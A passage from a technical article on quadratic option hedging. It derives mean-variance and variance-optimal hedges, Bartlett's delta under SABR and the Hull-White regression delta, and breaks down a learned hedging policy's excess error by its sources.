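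mean-variance ratio = local ratio + (E[ΔS] / E[ΔS²]) × (option value − account),

where the fraction is 2/50 = 0.04. This simple form holds because the size of the drift relative to the variance is the same in every state. The bets lower the mean-square hedging error from 4.54 to 4.40, or about 3%, even with this exaggerated drift. If the drift is zero the fraction is zero, and the two hedges coincide.

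The same example shows why Föllmer and Sondermann's original definition fails when the price has a drift. It requires a strategy to minimize the remaining risk, meaning the expected square of all future cash adjustments, on every date. On the first day, the best plan for the second period includes the bets. After the first move, once the trader has settled the first cash adjustment, the bets only add risk and the best plan is the local one, so no strategy can minimize the remaining risk on both dates.

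Schweizer's solution, which Nguyen (2002), in *Hedging of Contingent Claims in Incomplete Markets*, sets out with proofs, is to test a strategy only against small changes made over short intervals, and to let those intervals shrink. A strategy passes this test if its cumulative cost is a martingale and is uncorrelated with the random part of the price, ignoring the drift. Such a strategy exists exactly when the payoff splits into

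payoff = C₀ + ∫₀ᵀ H_t dS_t + L_T,

with L uncorrelated with the random part of S. This is the Föllmer-Schweizer decomposition. It looks like the earlier split, but S now has a drift, so C₀ is no longer the plain expected payoff and the simple projection that gave H no longer applies directly.

Föllmer and Schweizer reduce the problem to the driftless case by replacing the actual probabilities with new ones that remove the drift from the price. The new probabilities change everything else as little as possible, in the sense that any martingale uncorrelated with the random part of the price must remain a martingale. This assignment of probabilities to paths is called the minimal martingale measure. The option value is the expected payoff under the new probabilities, and when prices move continuously, the covariation formula gives the hedge ratio. In the example, the probabilities of a rise,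 no move and a fall change from 0.35, 0.5 and 0.15 to about 0.228, 0.543 and 0.228. The average price change is now zero, and the expected payoff over two steps is 3.52, the same starting amount as before.

In SABR, the minimal measure shifts the stock's shock to cancel the drift μ and leaves the independent part of the volatility shock unchanged. Because the stock and volatility shocks have correlation ρ, volatility gains a drift of −ρvμ per year. With ρ = 0.5, v = 0.475 and μ = 5%, this lowers volatility by about 0.1 percentage points over 30 days, so the change of probabilities is a small correction for a short-dated option.

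### Which of the two a trained policy learns

A policy trained to minimize the squared final hedging error, with a self-financing account, approximates mean-variance hedging. Hientzsch uses this objective. Training on the variance of each day's result would lead towards local risk-minimization instead, but Hientzsch notes that a step-by-step objective also requires a price for the option on every day.

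The distinction barely matters for the 30-day call. Hientzsch writes the discounted stock price without a drift, so the two hedges agree. If the 5% drift listed among the default parameters is active, the mean-variance hedger adds about μ/(σ²S) = 0.0125 of a share for each unit by which the account falls short. A typical shortfall of 0.36, the standard deviation of the error from daily delta hedging under Black-Scholes, changes the holding by less than 0.005 of a share. The policy could not learn this rule exactly, since none of its inputs measures the shortfall.

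Longer options and stronger drifts make the difference larger, and random volatility makes the mean-variance solution harder to compute. With a constant μ, the ratio μ/σ_t² changes whenever volatility does, so the hedger must account for how attractive betting on the drift will be later. The right measure for valuing the option is then generally no longer the minimal measure. *A guided tour through quadratic hedging approaches* (Schweizer, 1999) surveys the field and explains how local risk-minimization, the decomposition and the minimal measure are related.

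The mean-variance problem also needs a market where identical cash flows have the same price. Černý and Czichowsky (2024) prove in *The law of one price in quadratic hedging and mean–variance portfolio selection* that this is the weakest condition under which the problem is well defined. If a simulator violated this condition, a trader could create a sure payment at no cost, and the starting amount would be meaningless.

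### Hedging without seeing volatility

The best possible hedge also depends on what the trader knows. Bartlett's delta uses the current volatility, which is not an input to Hientzsch's policies. Föllmer and Schweizer (1990), in *Hedging of Contingent Claims under Incomplete Information*, studied a trader who lacks information that would make a perfect hedge possible. As Nguyen explains, this trader's best strategy is a projection of the fully informed one, meaning the closest approximation to it that uses only the available information.

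Take again the 30-day call with ten days left and the stock at 103, where the practitioner delta is 0.89 at an implied volatility of 15% and 0.73 at 30%. Suppose the two volatilities are equally likely, the trader can't tell which applies, and the stock and volatility shocks are uncorrelated, so that the informed hedge is simply the practitioner delta. An error in the hedge ratio costs variance in proportion to the squared volatility, so the 30% case counts four times as much as the 15% case. The best single ratio is

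0.2 × 0.89 + 0.8 × 0.73 = 0.76,

which is well below the plain average of 0.81. It is wrong by 0.13 in one case and by 0.03 in the other, and those errors add to the intrinsic risk of the informed hedger.

The smallest possible mean-square hedging error is therefore higher without access to volatility than with it. Comparing a policy that cannot see volatility with Bartlett's delta measures both the missing information and any flaws in the policy. The difference in minimum error narrows if the policy sees past prices, because the size of recent moves is evidence about volatility.

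### Should gains count against a hedge?

The squared error treats a gain of 2.5 as being as bad as a loss of 2.5, but option sellers don't see them that way. Föllmer and Leukert (1999), in *Efficient hedging*, later proposed a one-sided alternative that ignores gains and minimizes the expected loss, weighted by a function that expresses how much the seller dislikes losses of different sizes. The level of risk the seller accepts determines where the hedge falls between no hedge and a superhedge, which never loses. In the one-period example, the cheapest superhedge starts with 5 and holds half a share. It breaks even if the stock moves and gains 5 if it does not, but it costs twice the expected payoff, which few customers would pay.

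The objection is much weaker when the price has no drift, because every hedge with the same starting amount then has the same average error. If the starting amount is the expected payoff, that average is zero, so expected gains and expected losses are equal in size. A trader cannot reduce the expected loss without giving up the same amount of expected gain, so a criterion that penalizes gains also penalizes the losses that balance them. With a drift, this balance no longer holds, and one-sided criteria have more to offer. They also leave more room for speculation, as seen in the policies that François and colleagues trained on the worst half of outcomes.

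However, the mean-square error does not capture the shape of the error distribution. The hedge in the example loses 2.5 half the time and gains 2.5 the other half. A hedge that gains 0.83 nine times in ten and loses 7.5 otherwise has the same mean of zero and the same mean-square error of 6.25, but its worst loss is three times as large. A seller with limited capital would prefer the first hedge. A tester therefore needs a measure of large losses, such as expected shortfall, as well as the standard deviation.

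*Comparing quadratic and non-quadratic local risk minimization* proves that minimizing a non-quadratic local risk under the actual probabilities is essentially the same as minimizing a quadratic one under different but equivalent probabilities. Changing the probabilities can therefore account for some of the asymmetry, so the regression methods are less tied to a symmetric view of risk than they appear. However, the new probabilities are defined only implicitly, so the result does not give traders a ready method.

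### Whose probabilities?

The second objection is that the answer depends on the probability model. In the two-outcome currency example, the bank's hedge is the same whatever the chance of a rise. Föllmer and Schweizer point out that with more outcomes, the hedge ratio, the starting amount and the intrinsic risk typically all depend on the probabilities. In the one-period example, raising the drift from 0 to 2 changes the hedge ratio from 0.5 to 0.61. Föllmer and Sondermann show how the best strategy changes with the hedger's beliefs. Under stochastic volatility, even requiring the price to have no drift does not determine a single answer. *A general Multidimensional Monte Carlo Approach for Dynamic Hedging under stochastic volatility* notes that this is because there are infinitely many orthogonal decompositions, one for each martingale measure.

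In continuous time, the probabilities affect the hedge only through the option value C, because a different measure gives a different expected payoff. For a given C, the covariations ⟨S,C⟩ and ⟨S,S⟩ are properties of the paths, and changing the drift does not alter them. In SABR, the measures that remove the stock's drift differ in the drift they give to volatility. If the option trades, its market price supplies C, so the trader does not have to choose among these measures. The trader still needs to know how the option and stock prices move together, but can estimate this from data. Keller-Ressel cites a method by John Hull and Alan White that fits a correction to delta by regression, explicitly to minimize the variance of the hedging error.

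Small errors in the probabilities also have a limited effect, at least in simple markets. *Stability and asymptotic analysis of the Föllmer-Schweizer decomposition* finds that slightly perturbing a market with three outcomes per step changes both the hedging strategy and the option price little, and it gives formulas for the correction. This result need not extend to a policy trained on constant volatility and run on random volatility, because the training model omits a source of risk entirely rather than getting a parameter slightly wrong.

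In a simulated test the tester chooses the probabilities, so the variance-optimal hedge gives a definite lower bound on the mean-square hedging error for a given model, set of instruments, set of inputs and rebalancing frequency. The backward regression includes the error from trading only once a day, which the continuous-time formula leaves out. On market data nobody knows the true probabilities, so any such bound is an estimate and is subject to the errors of the model used to compute it.

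## Computing Bartlett's delta as the benchmark

On simulated SABR paths, the variance-optimal hedge is Bartlett's delta. A tester can compute it without regression, using a formula that takes the stock price, the current volatility, the time to expiry and the model's parameters. For the 30-day call, Bartlett's delta adds a correction of about 0.014 of a share to the practitioner delta.

### From the option's value to a hedge ratio

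By the definition of implied volatility, an option's market value always equals the Black-Scholes price at its own implied volatility Σ_t. Apart from the passage of time, the value can therefore change only through the stock price and through Σ_t:

dC_t = Delta_t dS_t + Vega_t dΣ_t + (terms in dt).

Vega is the rate at which the option's value changes with implied volatility. It equals S φ(d₊) √τ, where φ is the normal density, τ is the time to expiry, and d₊ is the Black-Scholes d₁ with Σ_t as the volatility. For the 30-day call, vega is 11.43, so a one-percentage-point rise in implied volatility adds 0.114 to the option's value.

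The hedge that minimizes the mean-square error is the projection d⟨S,C⟩/d⟨S,S⟩. Putting the expression for dC_t into it gives

H_t = Delta_t + Vega_t · d⟨Σ,S⟩_t / d⟨S,S⟩_t.

The dt terms vanish because they have no random part that could move with the price. The fraction is a regression slope, the average change in implied volatility per unit change in the stock price. If the slope is zero, the practitioner delta is already the best hedge. If implied volatility tends to rise with the price, the option gains more than delta per unit rise in the stock price, so its seller needs extra shares. In stock markets the slope is usually negative, so the seller needs fewer shares.

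Keller-Ressel proves this formula for any model in which the price and the option value are continuous martingales of finite variance, together with one for the error that remains:

MSHE = E[∫₀ᵀ Vega_t² dQ_t], with dQ = d⟨Σ,Σ⟩ − (d⟨Σ,S⟩)² / d⟨S,S⟩.

Q accumulates the part of the movement in implied volatility that the stock price doesn't explain. The same formula applies to the practitioner delta, with the whole of d⟨Σ,Σ⟩ in place of dQ. In theory, the correction therefore never makes the hedge worse, and its benefit depends on how much of the volatility movement the price can explain.

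### The SABR formula in five steps

To find the slope, a tester needs implied volatility as a function of the stock price and the current volatility σ. SABR has no exact formula for this function, but the approximation that Hagan and colleagues derived in 2002 is accurate for short-dated options. The calculation below uses only the approximation's leading term.

1. Measure how far the stock is from the strike: z = (v/σ) ln(S/K).
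2. Compute I = √(1 − 2ρz + z²) and D = ln[(I + z − ρ)/(1 − ρ)].
3. Set f = z/D. The implied volatility is Σ = σf.
4. Compute F₁ = f²/I and F₂ = (f − F₁)/z. F₁ is the rate at which Σ changes with σ, and vF₂/S is the rate at which it changes with the stock price when σ stays fixed.
5. Combine them: Bartlett's delta = Φ(d₊) + v φ(d₊) √τ (ρF₁ + F₂).

The last step follows from splitting the volatility shock into the part that moves with the stock and the part that doesn't. A price change dS comes with an average change in σ of (ρv/S) dS. Per unit of price, implied volatility therefore changes by F₁ρv/S through σ and by vF₂/S directly. Multiplying the sum by vega, Sφ(d₊)√τ, cancels the S and gives the formula.

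When the stock price equals the strike, z is zero and steps 3 and 4 divide zero by zero. The limits are f = 1, F₁ = 1 and F₂ = −ρ/2. Here are the results with σ = 20%, v = 0.475 and ρ = 0.5, at the start and in one later state.

| Quantity | 30 days left, stock at 100 | 10 days left, stock at 103 |
|---|---|---|
| z | 0 | 0.070 |
| Implied volatility Σ | 20% | 19.66% |
| F₁ | 1 | 0.999 |
| F₂ | −0.25 | −0.234 |
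| Practitioner delta | 0.511 | 0.822 |
| Correction | 0.0136 | 0.0054 |
| Bartlett's delta | 0.525 | 0.828 |

Two misprints in Keller-Ressel's paper matter to anyone who codes the hedge from it. One formula for F₂ should have 2/y rather than 2/η, where the paper's y equals −2z. The appendix also gives F₂ at the money as 0 instead of −ρ/2, which would double the first correction in the table to 0.027.

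Close to the money, F₁ is nearly 1 and F₂ is nearly −ρ/2, so the correction simplifies to

correction ≈ (ρv/2) φ(d₊) √τ.

At the start this is 0.119 × 0.399 × 0.287 = 0.0136. In the later state it gives 0.0051 instead of 0.0054.

The factor of one half comes from two movements that partly cancel. When the stock rises by 1, σ rises by about 0.24 percentage points on average, and the whole curve of implied volatilities rises with it. With a positive ρ, the curve also slopes upward across strikes and moves sideways with the stock price, so the strike of 100 ends up on a lower part of the curve. This reduces the rise in its implied volatility by about 0.12 points. Multiplying the net rise of 0.12 points by a vega of 0.114 per point gives the 0.0136.

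### From the 2002 delta to the variance-optimal one

The delta that Hagan and colleagues published with the SABR model in 2002 already contained a correction, vega times the change in implied volatility per unit change in price with σ fixed. This correction includes the curve's sideways movement but not its rise, so to first order it has the same size as Bartlett's correction and the opposite sign. For the 30-day call, the 2002 delta is 0.498, the practitioner delta is 0.511 and Bartlett's is 0.525.

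In a short 2006 article in *Wilmott* magazine, Bruce Bartlett argued that if the shocks to price and volatility are correlated, a trader calculating delta should add the average change in σ that accompanies a price move, (ρv/S) dS, instead of holding σ fixed. He also observed that the new delta hardly depended on how the trader had fitted the model.

That second property matters because the data can't determine the exponent β in SABR. In the general model the random part of the price change is σ_t S^β dW_t, and β = 1 gives the lognormal form. A lower β and a negative ρ both tilt the implied-volatility curve downward across strikes. Hagan and colleagues fitted the curve for one interest-rate option equally well with β = 0 and β = 1. Traders therefore fix β by habit or taste, then fit the other parameters.

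Suppose the implied volatility of 30-day options is 20% at the money and falls by 0.1 percentage points for each 1% rise in the strike. Matching this slope requires ρv = −0.2 if β = 1 and no correlation if β = 0. Both fits reproduce the same option prices, but to first order the 2002 delta is 0.523 under the first and 0.500 under the second, while Bartlett's delta is 0.500 under both.

Hagan and Lesniewski (2016), in *Bartlett's delta in the SABR model*, explained the pattern. They showed that, near the money,

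Bartlett's delta ≈ practitioner delta + vega × skew,

where the skew is the slope of the implied-volatility curve across strikes at the current price. Any reasonable fit reproduces the observed skew, so β drops out: entirely for an at-the-money option, and almost entirely for other strikes. In their plots of three fits to one curve, with β at 0, 0.5 and 1, the 2002 deltas differ visibly near the money and the Bartlett deltas almost coincide. A trader can also read the skew directly from quoted options and skip the fitting. It is safer not to take it from the paper's own expression for the skew, which omits ρ.

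According to Keller-Ressel, Stéphane Crépey had already proposed in 2004 adding vega times the slope of implied volatility in strike to the delta. In lognormal SABR, this correction agrees with Bartlett's to first order, since the slope is ρv/(2S) at the money.

Hagan and Lesniewski also reproduce a test by Agarwal and McWilliams (2010) of the rule's main assumption. Agarwal and McWilliams regressed daily changes in σ on the changes that the correlation predicts, using data on two swaptions between 2003 and 2010. The test checks an input to the hedge, not the hedging error.

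In 2022 Keller-Ressel proved that Bartlett's delta, itself an improvement on an earlier hedge, is the variance-optimal hedge in lognormal SABR. The only gap is that the proof uses the approximate formula for implied volatility instead of the exact one. As long as the model holds, no other hedge that trades only the stock can reduce the variance further.

### How much the correction saves

Keller-Ressel's error formulas compare the three deltas. Write A for the expected value of ∫ Vega² σ² dt over the option's life. To first order the mean-square hedging errors are

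- Bartlett's delta: v²A (1 − ρ²)
- practitioner delta: v²A (1 − ¾ρ²)
- 2002 SABR delta: v²A.

The practitioner delta's excess variance over Bartlett's is ρ²/4. The 2002 delta's excess is four times as large because its hedge ratio is wrong by twice as much. Replacing the practitioner delta with Bartlett's cuts the root-mean-square error by a fraction 1 − 2√((1−ρ²)/(4−3ρ²)). This formula doesn't depend on v, the strike or the option's life, but it is less accurate far from the money. Errors in the table are scaled so that the 2002 delta's error is 1.

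| Correlation, positive or negative | Practitioner delta | Bartlett's delta | Cut in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 30% |
| 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 45% |

The cut reaches one half only at a correlation of about 0.96. At a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, Bartlett's delta is the only one of the three with zero error.

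Without the first-order approximation, the mean-square error of the 2002 delta is always 1/(1−ρ²) times Bartlett's. At zero correlation the two hedges are the same, because σ then doesn't respond to the price on average. Both hedge slightly better than the practitioner delta at strikes away from the current price, because they account for the curve's sideways movement.

Keller-Ressel checked the formulas by simulating one-year calls with a starting volatility of 40% and v = 0.25, using 10,000 paths of 1,000 steps for each setting. The strikes ran from 0.6 to 1.66 times the stock price, and ρ took the values 0, −0.6, −0.8, −0.9 and −0.95. The simulated reductions in hedging error matched the first-order formula well. At strong correlations, the errors of Bartlett's delta were also more symmetric than those of the practitioner delta and had lighter tails, which matters to a seller who fears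 large losses. At ρ = −0.6 the two distributions differed little. Positive correlations gave similar results.

With 1,000 steps a year, the simulated trader rebalances about four times per trading day. The gain from Bartlett's delta is harder to see when trading is less frequent. For the 30-day call with v = 0.475 and ρ = 0.5, evaluating A on Black-Scholes paths gives root-mean-square errors under continuous trading of 0.161 for Bartlett's delta, 0.168 for the practitioner delta and 0.186 for the 2002 delta. Daily rebalancing adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.36. If the two errors are roughly uncorrelated, the totals are 0.394, 0.397 and 0.405, respectively.

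Bartlett's advantage over the practitioner delta is then less than 1%. A standard deviation estimated from 10,000 independent paths is uncertain by about 0.7%, even when the hedging errors are normally distributed. At these parameters, a policy with a much wider spread of hedging errors than Bartlett's delta would look almost as bad against the practitioner delta. The choice of benchmark starts to matter when the correlation is around 0.7 or stronger and the trader rebalances often.

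The error formulas also slightly understate the hedging error. Keller-Ressel uses the approximate implied volatility both to compute the hedge and to evaluate it, which leaves out the error in the approximation. Running the hedge on simulated paths and comparing the account with the actual payoff avoids this problem.

### What the formula takes for granted

Bartlett's delta is the best hedge for a trader who knows v and ρ, sees σ_t, and trades only the stock, continuously and without transaction costs. The price must also have no drift and follow lognormal SABR. A tester can meet most of these conditions in a simulator, but a trader in a real market can't.

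Wrong parameters do limited damage. To first order, the correction depends on the product ρv, and the added variance grows with the square of the error in that product. The practitioner delta amounts to estimating the product as zero, so any estimate between zero and twice the true value does better. In the 30-day example the true product is 0.24, so any estimate up to 0.475 helps. An estimate with the wrong sign is always worse than the practitioner delta. Taking ρ = 0.5 in a market where it is −0.5 gives the same error as the 2002 delta.

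A trader who can't observe σ_t but has option quotes can use the form based on the skew, which needs only implied volatilities. But Hagan and colleagues noted that in many markets implied volatility takes several days to adjust after a large price move. A hedge based on immediate adjustment will then be wrong on the first day.

*An Analysis of the Risk in Discretely Rebalanced Option Hedges and Delta-Based Techniques* (*Management Science*) shows that a delta hedge no longer minimizes variance when the trader rebalances at intervals. For the 30-day call under Black-Scholes, regressing the next day's option value on the next day's price gives a hedge ratio only 0.0004 above delta. That is about a thirty-fifth of Bartlett's correction, so a daily hedger can ignore it. A seller who sets the hedge once and leaves it for all 30 days should hold 0.011 more than delta, which is nearly as large as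 the correction. With trading costs, it is better to trade less than any of these formulas imply.

A trader who can also trade a second option can hedge the volatility shock itself. *Joint calibration of the volatility surface and variance term structure* (2025), a study of S&P 500 options, describes the usual method. The trader first takes an offsetting position in the second option, sized by the ratio of the two vegas, and then hedges the remaining delta with the underlying. For one 30-day call sold, the trader buys about 0.71 of a 60-day call with the same strike and 0.146 of a share. In SABR the implied volatilities of both options initially rise and fall almost together, so the position has almost no exposure to them, and the Bartlett corrections of the two options cancel.

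That recipe works for small moves. Daglish and Neely derive the combination of the stock and a second derivative contract that minimizes variance for a trader who rebalances at intervals under Heston-type stochastic volatility. If the price can jump, no hedge built from sensitivities to small moves is optimal, so *Joint calibration* also computes hedges that minimize the expected squared error using the distribution of the jumps.

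### When volatility behaves differently

In SABR, volatility shocks don't fade. If volatility rises from 20% to 22%, the model's forecast for every later date is 22%, so the full shock passes into implied volatility. In many other models, volatility tends to return to a normal level. Garnier and Sølna (2020) found in *Optimal Hedging Under Fast-Varying Stochastic Volatility* that when this return is fast, the practitioner delta is the optimal hedge using the underlying asset alone. A likely reason is that implied volatility reflects average volatility over the option's remaining life, which a shock lasting a few days barely changes. Bartlett's correction with SABR parameters would be too large in such a market.

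Rough-volatility models lie between these cases. Their volatility paths are more jagged than ordinary random walks, and the effect of a shock is strongest at first and then fades slowly. The Hurst parameter h measures the roughness. It is 1/2 in SABR, and lower values are rougher. For one such model, rough Bergomi, Keller-Ressel derives an approximate variance-optimal hedge with the same structure as Bartlett's delta. Near the money it reduces to

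correction ≈ ρv · √(2h) · τ^h · φ(d₊) / (h + 3/2),

where v is half of Keller-Ressel's η, as before. At h = 1/2 this is the SABR correction. The main change is in the dependence on the time left. Going from a one-year option to a 30-day one, the factor τ^h falls by 71% in SABR but only by 22% at h = 0.1.

The gain over the practitioner delta is smaller when volatility is rough. At a correlation of 0.9, the first-order formula predicts that the error falls by 21% for h = 0.1, compared with 30% in SABR. In the simulations, the hedge usually still beat the practitioner delta, but it did slightly worse when h was 0.2 or less and the options were far in the money.

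### A benchmark for market data

On market data nobody knows which model applies, so the slope of implied volatility on price has to come from the data. Hull and White (2017), in *Optimal delta hedging for options*, estimate it by regression. Their minimum-variance delta is

practitioner delta + φ(d₊) · (a + b·Delta + c·Delta²),

with a, b and c fitted to past option prices so as to minimize the variance of the hedging error. To estimate them, a tester first computes the error of the practitioner hedge for every option and day, which is the change in the option's price minus delta times the change in the stock price. The tester then regresses these errors on φ(d₊) times the price change, the same quantity times delta, and the same quantity times delta squared. The three coefficients are a, b and c, and the fitted hedge then goes to work on later days.

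The correction has no factor of √τ, so unlike SABR's it doesn't shrink as expiry approaches. In this respect it resembles a rough-volatility hedge with h close to zero. The SABR parameters that traders fit to market prices are consistent with this behaviour. For options on one-year interest-rate swaps, Hagan and colleagues found that v fell from 76% for one-month options to 27% for ten-year options, so no single v could fit every expiry.

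The Fields Institute's summary of a talk on the work, *Optimal Delta Hedging*, mentions ten years of data on options on stock indices and individual stocks. Hull and White report that their hedge did better on S&P 500 options than stochastic-volatility models, even when they refitted those models every day for each expiry. The improvement was larger for calls than for puts, and for indices than for single stocks.

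They score a hedge by its gain ratio, which Qiao and Wan (2024), in *Enhancing Black-Scholes Delta Hedging via Deep Learning*, define as

1 − (sum of squared hedging errors) / (sum of squared errors of the practitioner delta).

Each error here covers a single short period, such as a day, rather than the option's whole life. The gain ratio uses squared errors, so it is larger than the corresponding cut in root-mean-square error. SABR's predicted cut of 4% at a correlation of 0.5 is a gain ratio of about 8%, and its 30% cut at a correlation of 0.9 is a gain ratio of 52%. Qiao and Wan also follow Hull and White in dropping options that didn't trade, had less than 14 days left, or had a delta below 0.05 or above 0.95 in absolute value.

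Other work on market data gives the same ranking as the SABR formulas. Alexander and Nogueira compared well-known models on S&P 500 options and found that the minimum-variance hedges from different models were similar and on average performed better than Black-Scholes. The poorest hedges were plain price sensitivities from scale-invariant models, in which only the ratio of price to strike matters. Lognormal SABR is such a model, and its plain sensitivity is the 2002 delta.

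More flexible methods can do somewhat better. In a London School of Economics post, researchers describe a neural network that beat Black-Scholes by about 15% on both S&P 500 and Euro Stoxx 50 options, and attribute the gain to the link between price and volatility. In their review, Qiao and Wan report that a linear regression that includes the practitioner delta performs about as well as that network. They also list later networks and kernel methods that beat Hull and White's three-coefficient formula. For testing a learned policy, Hull and White's regression hedge has the advantage that anyone can reproduce it from the three coefficients.

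The regression's weakness is that the link between price and volatility changes over time. One fitted to earlier years would have given the reduced hedge that raised variance in Zernikov's 2023 test.

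## Tracing extra variance to its causes

A learned policy can have a wider spread than Bartlett's delta on SABR paths for several reasons at once. It may not see the current volatility, it may lack the correction for the link between price and volatility, and its network may be badly trained. Some of its spread also comes from sources that affect Bartlett's delta just as much. For the 30-day call, with v = 0.475 and ρ = 0.5, a perfectly trained Black-Scholes policy should have a standard deviation only about 2% above the benchmark's. (The figures for this call are fresh calculations from the formulas below, not results of a published test. They assume no drift, free trading and a starting amount equal to the expected payoff.)

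### What a wrong hedge ratio costs

By the theory of quadratic hedging, the mean-square hedging error (MSHE) of any hedge θ is the error of the variance-optimal hedge θ* plus a penalty for the distance between the two. Keller-Ressel derives a formula for the error of an arbitrary hedge in terms of delta, vega and implied volatility, and completing the square in it gives the same result:

MSHE(θ) = MSHE(θ*) + E∫₀ᵀ (θ_t − θ*_t)² d⟨S,S⟩_t.

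Every departure from θ* adds variance, because the extra variance depends on the square of the difference. Holding 0.05 of a share too many adds as much variance as holding 0.05 too few, and an error in one direction doesn't cancel an opposite error the next day. These departures don't change the average hedging error, which is the same for every hedge when the price has no drift.

In SABR, d⟨S,S⟩ = S²σ²dt, so a tester can measure the extra variance directly from a simulation. On each day of each path, the tester squares the difference between the policy's hedge ratio and Bartlett's delta and multiplies the result by S²σ²Δt. The sum over the days, averaged over the paths, is the extra variance. Leaving the payoff out of the calculation removes most of the sampling noise. With 10,000 paths, this method measures the small gap between the practitioner delta and Bartlett's delta to within about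 1%. Estimating the same gap from two separate sets of 10,000 hedging errors would fail, because the sampling error in each standard deviation is about as large as the gap.

If the hedge ratio is wrong by e throughout, or by a random amount with root-mean-square size e, the extra variance for the 30-day call is

e² × 100² × 0.2² × 30/365 = 32.9 e².

Small errors in the hedge ratio add little to the standard deviation, but larger ones soon outweigh all other sources of variation. Bartlett's delta with daily rebalancing has a standard deviation of 0.394. An error of 0.02 in the hedge ratio raises it to 0.41, an error of 0.05 to 0.49, an error of 0.1 to 0.70 and an error of 0.2 to 1.21.

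The formula also works backwards. Given the standard deviations of a policy and of the benchmark on the same price process, the typical error in the policy's hedge ratio is

e = √[(SD² of policy − SD² of benchmark) / (S²σ²T)].

A policy whose spread is twice that of Bartlett's delta must have been wrong by about 0.12 of a share on a typical day.

### The variance that no stock hedge avoids

Bartlett's own 0.394 has two sources. One is volatility risk, the part of the movement in volatility that is independent of the stock. Its variance is v²(1 − ρ²)A, where A is the expected value of ∫ Vega²σ²dt. For an at-the-money call, vega is Sφ(d₊)√τ, and the average of φ(d₊)² over Black-Scholes paths at time t is close to

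(1/2π) √((T − t)/(T + t)).

Multiplying by the remaining time T − t and integrating over the option's life gives (3π/4 − 2)T²/2π, so

A = S²σ²T² (3π/4 − 2)/2π = 400 × 0.00676 × 0.0567 = 0.153.

The variance is 0.2256 × 0.75 × 0.153 = 0.026, which is a standard deviation of 0.161, or 7% of the premium.

The other source is trading only once a day. Let Γ be the rate at which delta changes with the price, which is 0.0696 for this call on the first day. The error from one day is about

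½Γ [(ΔS)² − S²σ²Δt].

This reproduces the losses and gains of the trader in the opening example. If the stock moves by 3, the loss is ½ × 0.0696 × (9 − 1.1) = 0.27, and if it doesn't move the trader gains 0.04. For a normal price move the variance of this error is ½Γ²S⁴σ⁴(Δt)². The average of Γ² over the paths is about 1/(2πS²σ²√(T² − t²)), and adding up the days gives a total of

S²σ²Δt/8 = 400/(8 × 365) = 0.137,

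or a standard deviation of 0.37. That is slightly too high, because near expiry the formula lets Γ grow without limit while the actual error of a single day stays finite. An exact day-by-day sum gives 0.36.

The rebalancing error depends on the square of the stock's move and the volatility risk on an independent shock, so the two are nearly uncorrelated and their variances add: 0.130 + 0.026 = 0.156, which gives a standard deviation of 0.394. Rebalancing accounts for five sixths of this variance. A trader would have to rebalance about five times a day to reduce the rebalancing error to the size of the volatility risk.

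### The price-volatility correction and the missing volatility

Even with perfect training, a policy trained on Black-Scholes paths has two further disadvantages on SABR paths. It has learned the Black-Scholes delta at 20% volatility, so it lacks Bartlett's correction and keeps using the delta for 20% volatility after volatility has changed.

Leaving out the correction adds v²Aρ²/4 = 0.0022 to the benchmark's variance. That term alone corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.046, but it raises the total standard deviation only from 0.394 to 0.397.

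The extra variance from ignoring volatility depends on the stock price. The calculation below is for the practitioner delta with 20 days left and the stock at 105.

| Implied volatility | σ√τ | d₁ | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0468 | 1.066 | 0.86 |
| 30% | 0.0702 | 0.730 | 0.77 |

If volatility is 30%, a policy that assumes 20% holds 0.09 of a share too many. Over one day this adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.15, nearly as much as volatility risk adds over the option's whole life. A volatility of 30% is a stress case, however, because after ten days with v = 0.475, one standard deviation of the change in volatility is about 8% of its level, or 1.6 percentage points, and reaching 30% would take a move of five standard deviations. At a volatility of 21.6%, delta is 0.84, and the policy holds only 0.018 of a share too many. The error is even smaller near the strike, where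 delta hardly depends on volatility.

To first order in v, using σ₀ instead of σ_t changes delta by φ(d₁)·d₂·(σ_t − σ₀)/σ₀. Squaring this change, allowing for the slope of SABR's implied-volatility curve, and averaging over paths as before gives an extra variance of 0.0056 relative to the practitioner delta, or a standard deviation of 0.075.

The two handicaps partly cancel. When ρ is positive, volatility has usually risen if the stock has risen. The call is then in the money, and the policy's outdated, too low volatility gives too high a delta. If the stock has fallen, volatility has usually fallen with it, and the outdated figure is too high, which for an out-of-the-money call again gives too high a delta. The missing correction makes the hedge ratio too low in both cases. With a negative ρ all these signs reverse, and the errors still offset each other. The extra variance of the 20% Black-Scholes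 delta over Bartlett's delta is therefore less than the sum of the parts:

(S²σ²v²T²/2π) × [(1 − ρ²)(4 − 5π/4) + ρ²(9π/4 − 7)] = 0.0970 × 0.0719 = 0.0070.

The total standard deviation is √(0.1555 + 0.0070) = 0.403. The cancellation is greater at stronger correlations. For this at-the-money call at ρ = 0.9, hedging at a constant 20% volatility is slightly better than using the practitioner delta, even though the practitioner delta uses the current volatility.

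Of the 0.0070, about 0.0053 comes from the part of volatility that is independent of the stock. No function of today's price and the date can recover that part. The policy would need volatility itself as an input, or an estimate of it from the size of recent price moves.

### Training error

The remaining cause is training error, the difference between the network's output and the hedge that perfect training would have produced. For a Black-Scholes policy, that hedge is the delta at 20% volatility. Training error has no formula, but an in-model test isolates it. Black-Scholes paths have no volatility risk and need no delta correction, so any excess over the 0.36 standard deviation from daily rebalancing comes from the network. For example, an in-model standard deviation of 0.40 implies a typical error of 0.03 in the hedge ratio. The same error on SABR paths would raise the standard deviation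 from 0.403 to 0.44. The error can also be larger on SABR paths, because random volatility takes the stock to prices that rarely occurred in training.

The table adds the five sources one at a time. The last is a training error of 0.1 of a share, with random sign.

| Source | Standard deviation alone | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility risk that stock can't hedge | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| Daily rebalancing | 0.36 | 0.394 |
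| No price-volatility correction | 0.046 | 0.397 |
| Volatility held at 20% | 0.075 | 0.403 |
| Training error of 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

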